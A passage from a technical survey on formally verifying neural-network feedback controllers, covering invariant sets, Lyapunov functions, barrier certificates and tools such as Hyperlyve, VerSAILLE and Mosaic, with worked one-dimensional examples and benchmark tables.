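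Slopes that are not whole numbers can make the denominators grow. Kurganskyy and Potapov proved that the problem is still decidable if no prime number divides both the numerator of one slope and the denominator of another. Slopes of 2/3 and 4/3 meet this condition, but 2/3 and 3/2 do not. Their theorem allows any number of pieces. It covers every linear plant with one state variable and a decision-tree controller that maps the permitted interval into itself, because the controller's output is constant on each piece and all slopes are therefore equal. But the theorem applies only when the target is a single state. Extending it to intervals could also answer an open question about writing numbers in a fractional base.

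### Worst cases and trained controllers

These theorems concern algorithms that must handle every closed loop, including ones that nobody would build. The hard examples store a long computation in the digits of the state, which requires extraordinary precision. In the construction by Bournez and colleagues, a formula with 5 variables and 10 clauses requires slopes only about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁴ wide. Subtracting a number that small from 1/4 in double precision leaves 1/4 unchanged. A real controller also has to work despite measurement errors, which would wipe out all but the first few digits of such a state.

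There is no obvious reason for training to produce controllers that behave like the tent map, which pulls neighbouring states apart at every step. A good controller brings many different states together near the goal. Hanin and Rolnick's results on activation patterns also suggest that the worst case is unusual, since typical networks have far fewer cells than the maximum possible. But none of this proves that trained controllers are easy to analyse. A controller can push states together in most places and still separate them near an obstacle or a wall, and the theorems do not determine how many pieces its safe region will have.

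Undecidability also allows proofs about particular controllers. Korda searched for a Lyapunov function with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, and proved stability in examples with up to 50 state variables and with networks of several hundred units. If the search fails, one can try a larger program, but undecidability implies that no formula can give a sufficient size in advance. Löfberg concludes that any general method must sometimes return no verdict, sometimes run forever, or rely on conditions that some stable systems fail.

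## States that never reach the goal and never leave

In the one-dimensional example, only the points 0.6 and −0.6 are trapped, and random samples almost never hit them. A small change to the plant traps a whole interval. Suppose a soft stop adds the term −2 max(0, x − 0.7) to the closed loop. Nothing changes up to 0.7, but every state above 0.7 now moves to 0.8. A trajectory that starts at 0.61 goes through 0.62, 0.64, 0.68 and 0.76 to 0.8 and stays there.

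All states from 0.6 to 1, a fifth of the permitted set, are now trapped. They satisfy a specification that only forbids leaving the permitted set, but not one that requires reaching the goal.

Growing the regions never classifies these states. The backward recursion from the goal approaches 0.6 from below, and the recursion from outside the permitted set finds no states on the right, because none there leave any more. The polytopic tree algorithm discards every simulation that starts in the interval, and as it labels the rest of the permitted set, nearly all new samples fall in the interval. Splitting into boxes is even worse, because no box inside the interval is safe or unsafe, so the method keeps splitting all of them. In n dimensions, the number of undecided boxes of side h then grows like 1/hⁿ instead of 1/hⁿ⁻¹. A longer horizon doesn't help, because at any finite horizon a trapped state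 looks the same as one that needs more steps.

The closed loop sends every state in [0.7, 0.9] to 0.8, which lies in the same interval. Checking this one step is enough to prove that a trajectory starting in the interval stays there at every later step. The interval lies inside the permitted set and contains no goal states, so these trajectories never reach the goal and never leave the permitted set.

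### Invariant sets

The interval [0.7, 0.9] is an invariant set. To test whether a polytope S is invariant under a PWA closed loop, we check that every state in S has its successor in S. Within one affine cell, the successor is an affine function of the state, so one linear program per face of S finds the successor that comes closest to crossing that face or goes furthest beyond it. A MILP can instead cover all cells at once. For a controller with N units, this MILP needs about N binary variables, while a set check over T steps needs about NT.

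Whether the test succeeds depends on the choice of S. The interval [0.7, 0.75] fails because its states move to 0.8, although all of them are trapped. The interval [0.59, 1] fails because 0.59 moves to 0.58. One way to find a candidate is to run long simulations and draw a box around the area where they settle. The area where Sadraddini and colleagues saw the pendulum chatter against the wall would be a natural place to try this.

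Once we have an invariant set, we can grow a region backwards from it, as Vincent and Schwager did for their regions of attraction. One step back from [0.7, 0.9] gives all states from 0.65 to 1, two steps lower the bottom end to 0.625, and each further step halves its distance to 0.6. In the polytopic tree algorithm, [0.7, 0.9] could be the root of a third tree, whose polytopes are labeled "trapped". Region growing can't produce this root by itself, so a set check has to confirm it first.

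The conclusion also holds if a disturbance of up to 0.1 in either direction acts at every step, because the successors of [0.7, 0.9] still lie in [0.7, 0.9].

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Invariance shows that trajectories stay in a set, but a reach-avoid specification also requires them to reach the goal. A Lyapunov function V can prove that they do. It assigns a number to every state, and that number must fall by at least a fixed ε > 0 at every step until the trajectory reaches the goal. If V is nonnegative, a trajectory that starts at x₀ reaches the goal within V(x₀)/ε steps.

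In the one-dimensional example, V(x) = |x| works on [−0.59, 0.59]. In the middle piece the state halves, so V falls by at least 0.05 as long as |x| ≥ 0.1. In the right-hand piece V falls by x − (2x − 0.6) = 0.6 − x, which is at least 0.01 up to x = 0.59. Every trajectory from this interval therefore reaches the goal within (0.59 − 0.1)/0.01 = 49 steps. The true maximum is seven, but we obtained the bound without following any trajectory. With a smaller ε, the same function covers states closer to 0.6, but not 0.6 itself.

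The interval [−0.59, 0.59] is also the set where V ≤ 0.59. A trajectory along which V falls cannot leave a set of the form {V ≤ c}, so it stays among the states that the check has covered. It must stay there because V is guaranteed to fall only at those states.

A barrier certificate h proves that trajectories never reach a forbidden set. It is non-negative on the initial set and negative on the forbidden set (Lv and colleagues use the opposite signs). No trajectory can pass from h ≥ 0 to h < 0, so the set {h ≥ 0} is invariant.

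| Certificate | What it proves | Condition in discrete time | Condition in continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant set S | Trajectories stay in S | Every state in S has its successor in S | On the boundary of S, the motion does not point outwards |
| Lyapunov function V | Trajectories reach the goal | V falls by at least ε at every step outside the goal | V falls at a rate of at least ε outside the goal |
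| Barrier certificate h | Trajectories avoid the forbidden set | If h ≥ 0 now, then h ≥ 0 after one step | The motion does not lead out of {h ≥ 0} where h = 0 |

In continuous time, a trajectory has to cross the boundary of a set to leave it, so checking the boundary is enough. In discrete time, a state can jump over the boundary from the interior. For example, the tent map sends both ends of [0.3, 0.8] to points inside the interval (0.6 and 0.4), but it sends the interior point 0.5 to 1, which is outside. For the discrete-time loops in the examples, the check must therefore cover the whole set.

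### Checking a boundary cell by cell

Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, applied the boundary condition to continuous-time linear plants with PWA network controllers. Their set is a polytope with polytopic obstacles cut out, so it need not be convex. They divide each face of the boundary along the affine cells of the closed loop. On each piece, the velocity is an affine function of the state, so its outward component is largest at a corner. The set is invariant if and only if the velocity does not point outward at any of these corners. The check always finishes with a yes or a no.

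The algorithm can ignore cells that do not touch the boundary. For a robot moving in a plane with two obstacles, increasing the number of hidden units from 32 to 512 raised the number of cells from 125 to 1,835 and the running time from 28 seconds to 76 minutes. The number of state variables has a much stronger effect. For a chain of wagons connected by springs, with a controller of only 16 hidden units, Jouret and colleagues counted 37 cells with two state variables and 8,120 with eight, and the running time rose from 6 seconds to 27 minutes.

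In this method, the designer chooses the set, and its faces are known in advance. In a barrier certificate that is itself a ReLU network, the boundary h = 0 is a bent surface that runs through many of the network's cells. In each cell, h has a constant gradient w, so it changes at the rate w·f(x), where f(x) is the velocity at x. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) shows that the set {h ≥ 0} is invariant if and only if w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every point of the boundary h = 0 in every cell that the boundary crosses or runs along. The check can skip cells that the boundary touches only at a corner or an edge. An earlier exact condition also required examining every combination of cells that meet at a boundary point, up to 2ᵏ − 1 combinations for k cells.

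The algorithm finds the first cell by taking one point with h > 0 and one with h < 0 and repeatedly halving the segment between them. It then follows the boundary from cell to neighbouring cell, which finds all the relevant cells if the boundary is connected. In each cell, an optimiser searches for a point where w·f(x) is negative. If the system is linear, this search is a linear program. Otherwise the optimiser may miss such a point, so a solver for nonlinear inequalities has to confirm that none exists.

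Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates for four systems with two to six state variables, and proved 17 correct and refuted the other seven. The earlier method confirmed five, all for the two-dimensional system, and otherwise returned no verdict or ran out of memory. Running times ranged from 4 seconds in two dimensions to 8.6 hours in six, where the certificate had only 24 units. A refutation shows that {h ≥ 0} is not invariant, but the system could still be safe, and a different certificate could prove it.

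### Hyperlyve

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, train a ReLU network as a Lyapunov function V and then check it cell by cell. The cells here belong to V and not to the closed loop, which has to be smooth. The program runs two tests in each cell:

- V must be positive everywhere except at the origin, where it is zero. Since V is affine in the cell, it is enough to evaluate it at the corners.
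- V must fall along every trajectory. Its gradient g is constant in the cell, so the program has to show that g·f(x) is negative there. It bounds f on a box around the cell, tightens the bound with linear programs, and splits the box if the result is still inconclusive.

If a test fails, the program returns a counterexample from that cell, and the next round of training uses it. For PWA dynamics, g·f(x) is affine wherever f is, so the second test would reduce to a linear program.

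Checking positivity is coNP-complete in general, but it takes polynomial time if the corners of all cells are given. Listing the cells is therefore the hard part. Hyperlyve divides the domain into the cells of the first layer, then divides each of those along the second layer, and so on. Processors can work on different first-layer cells without sharing a list of the cells found so far.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared this part of the program with RPM and a newer tool, Relucent, on a 64-core computer with a limit of one hour:

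| Network | Inputs | Cells | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander controller | 8 | 734 | 3.8 s | 36.5 s | 4.6 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 39,835 | 350 s | 1,212 s | 8.0 s |
| TaxiNet (taxiing by camera) | 2 | 280,217 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 77.6 s |
| Rejoin (aerospace control) | 8 | 6,370,164 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 940 s |

The figure of "over 150 times faster" compares the method with the slower of its two competitors on ACAS Xu. On the same network, it is about 44 times faster than RPM. Even so, a list of several hundred thousand cells no longer has to be a major obstacle. The computation for Vincent and Schwager's taxiing aircraft, which had a third as many cells as TaxiNet, took 44 hours, though with a different network and computer.

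Listing the cells first also made the Lyapunov checks faster. For a robot arm with four state variables and a tanh controller of 256 units, Hyperlyve confirmed a valid Lyapunov function in 143 seconds. α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, Vibecheck, checked the whole domain at once and did not finish within an hour. For an invalid function on a system with three state variables, all three programs found a first counterexample in about two seconds. Hyperlyve then found one in each of 221 failing cells within 12 seconds, so training can use many counterexamples instead of one.

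Yarbrough and colleagues say that their method certifies the whole domain, but it certifies only the largest set {V ≤ c} that fits inside the domain, apart from a tiny excluded box around the origin. A decrease in V throughout a box does not prove that trajectories stay in the box. In one of their test systems, ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₂, where the dots denote rates of change, and the domain is the square [−10, 10]². At the state (9, 9), x₁ grows at a rate of −9 + 81 = 72, so the trajectory leaves the square almost at once. It later returns and converges to the origin, because this system is known to be stable from every starting state, but a check confined to the square can't establish that.

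The smoothness requirement also excludes most ReLU controllers. The proof needs smoothness to rule out trajectories that circle forever along the edges between cells, where V might stay constant.

### VerSAILLE and Mosaic

For many plants, control engineers have already worked out an invariant set by hand. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, a method for reusing such results. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are acceptable in each state. A proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for programs that interact with physical systems, shows that any controller obeying the envelope is safe for unlimited time.

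In the cruise control example, a car approaches the car in front at relative speed v with a gap p, and can decelerate at up to B. It needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing in, so the invariant set consists of the states with p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B). The envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations only if the gap will still be large enough at the next decision.

The verifier still has to check whether there is a state in the invariant set where the network's next action is one that the envelope forbids. If no such state exists, the closed loop is safe forever, and the verifier never has to simulate the plant.

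These conditions contain squares and products, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Mosaic, the second part of the method, encloses them between linear bounds and divides the inputs so that a standard verifier can search for possible breaches. When the verifier finds one, Mosaic determines the affine cell around it. The network is a single affine function in that cell, so an exact solver can decide whether the cell contains a real breach or the bounds produced a false one. Mosaic finds a breach if and only if one exists.

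Teuber and colleagues applied the method to collision-avoidance networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. Each network has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advice determines which network is used. The other aircraft flies level, and the analysis leaves out the advice "clear of conflict".

| Previous advice | Result | Cells with a breach | First breach | Full analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | – | – | 0.35 h |
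| Do not descend | Safe | – | – | 0.28 h |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Breaches | 49,428 | 0.04 h | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Breaches | 34,658 | 0.08 h | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Breaches | 5,360 | 0.97 h | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Breaches | 11,323 | 0.36 h | 4.89 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Breaches | 5,259 | 1.39 h | 3.66 h |
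| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Breaches | 7,846 | 0.53 h | 4.45 h |

The last two columns show the times for finding one counterexample and for producing a complete list on the same problem. The complete list took between about 3 and 136 times as long.

Each listed cell contains at least one breach of the envelope, but the network may satisfy the envelope everywhere else in the cell. A trajectory may also avoid a collision after a breach, because the envelope is only a sufficient condition for safety. The cells are therefore not sets of unsafe states, although Teuber and colleagues describe the lists as characterising the unsafe regions. States outside the cells are not necessarily safe either, because their trajectories may enter a listed cell later. Showing that a particular state is unsafe requires simulating from it. Teuber and colleagues did this for some states and found real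 collisions. In one of them, the network issues a descend advisory to a pilot who has been climbing, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

The lists are still useful for repair. One cruise control network with 256 ReLUs produced forbidden actions on about 3% of its inputs, and a simulation from one of the listed cells ended in a crash. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the runs in the listed cells. The remaining breaches all occurred at gaps of less than 0.08, where full braking can take over as a fallback. Verifying the retrained network took about two minutes. For comparison, they ran four tools that follow the closed loop forward in time, using 0.009% of the state space. Only one of them proved any safety, and its proof covered 0.1 seconds.

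### Certified domains of attraction

VerSAILLE proves that trajectories avoid failure, but not that they reach a goal. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) aim to prove both in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*. They look for the states from which every trajectory stays in the permitted set and converges to a given invariant set, regardless of disturbances.

Serry and colleagues start with a function that adds up a cost over the whole trajectory. The cost is zero on the target and infinite outside the permitted set. The total is finite exactly for the states they are looking for. In the one-dimensional example without the soft stop, we can use |x| as the cost inside the permitted set and the origin as the target. From 0.5 the total is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + … = 1.3, from 0.59 it is 3.25, and from 0.6 it is infinite because the state never moves. To keep the numbers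 bounded, they convert the total c into 1 − e⁻ᶜ, which gives 0.73, 0.96 and 1 for these three states.

The total from a state equals its own cost plus the total from its successor. This gives an equation between the values at one step and the next, and they train a network W to satisfy it as well as to match values from simulations. The network is only an approximation, so certification takes three further steps:

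1. Start from a small ellipsoid around the target from which classical methods prove convergence.
2. Enlarge the ellipsoid as long as a verifier can prove that its defining function falls by at least ε at every step in the added part.
3. Find two levels a < b such that the set {W ≤ a} lies inside the enlarged ellipsoid, no state in it moves beyond {W ≤ b} in one step, and W falls by at least ε at every step between the two levels.

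The verifier must also confirm that all these states lie in the permitted set and that their successors stay in the domain of the check. Every trajectory from {W ≤ b} then enters the ellipsoid after finitely many steps and converges from there. The set {W ≤ b} is therefore an inner approximation of the domain of attraction, obtained from checks that each cover only one step.

In the example, the fall in W shrinks to zero as the state approaches 0.6, so any fixed ε leaves a margin near the edge, as backward growth also does. Serry and colleagues use tanh networks for W and test them on nonlinear systems, but their theory covers continuous closed loops, including PWA ones, if trajectories near the target converge fast enough.

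### When the search for a certificate fails

A common objection to certificates is that failing to find one proves nothing. Jouret and colleagues raise it against methods that train a network as a barrier certificate. Training can fail because the closed loop is unsafe, because the network is too small or because the run was unlucky. Even the exact test by Ren and colleagues doesn't remove this ambiguity, because it decides only whether a given candidate is valid.

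A certificate always exists in principle for safe states, because the number of steps to the goal falls by one at every step and is therefore a Lyapunov function. The difficulty is finding a function simple enough to check. If the loop folds the state space like the tent map, the function may have to be nearly as complicated as the safe region. Stability is also undecidable in general, so there is no general rule for when to give up the search.

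Backward growth has the same weakness, because a state that is still unclassified after a thousand steps may be safe, unsafe or trapped. The practical solution is to search for proofs of all three outcomes. A Lyapunov function can prove that states reach the goal, a simulation can show that a state leaves, and an invariant set away from the goal can prove that states do neither. In the example with the soft stop, V(x) = |x| proves that states in [−0.59, 0.59] reach the goal. Backward growth from outside the permitted set classifies everything below −0.60625 as unsafe within six steps, and backward growth from [0.7, 0.9] classifies everything from 0.60625 to 1 as trapped in four. The two strips that remain unclassified have a combined width of less than 0.04.
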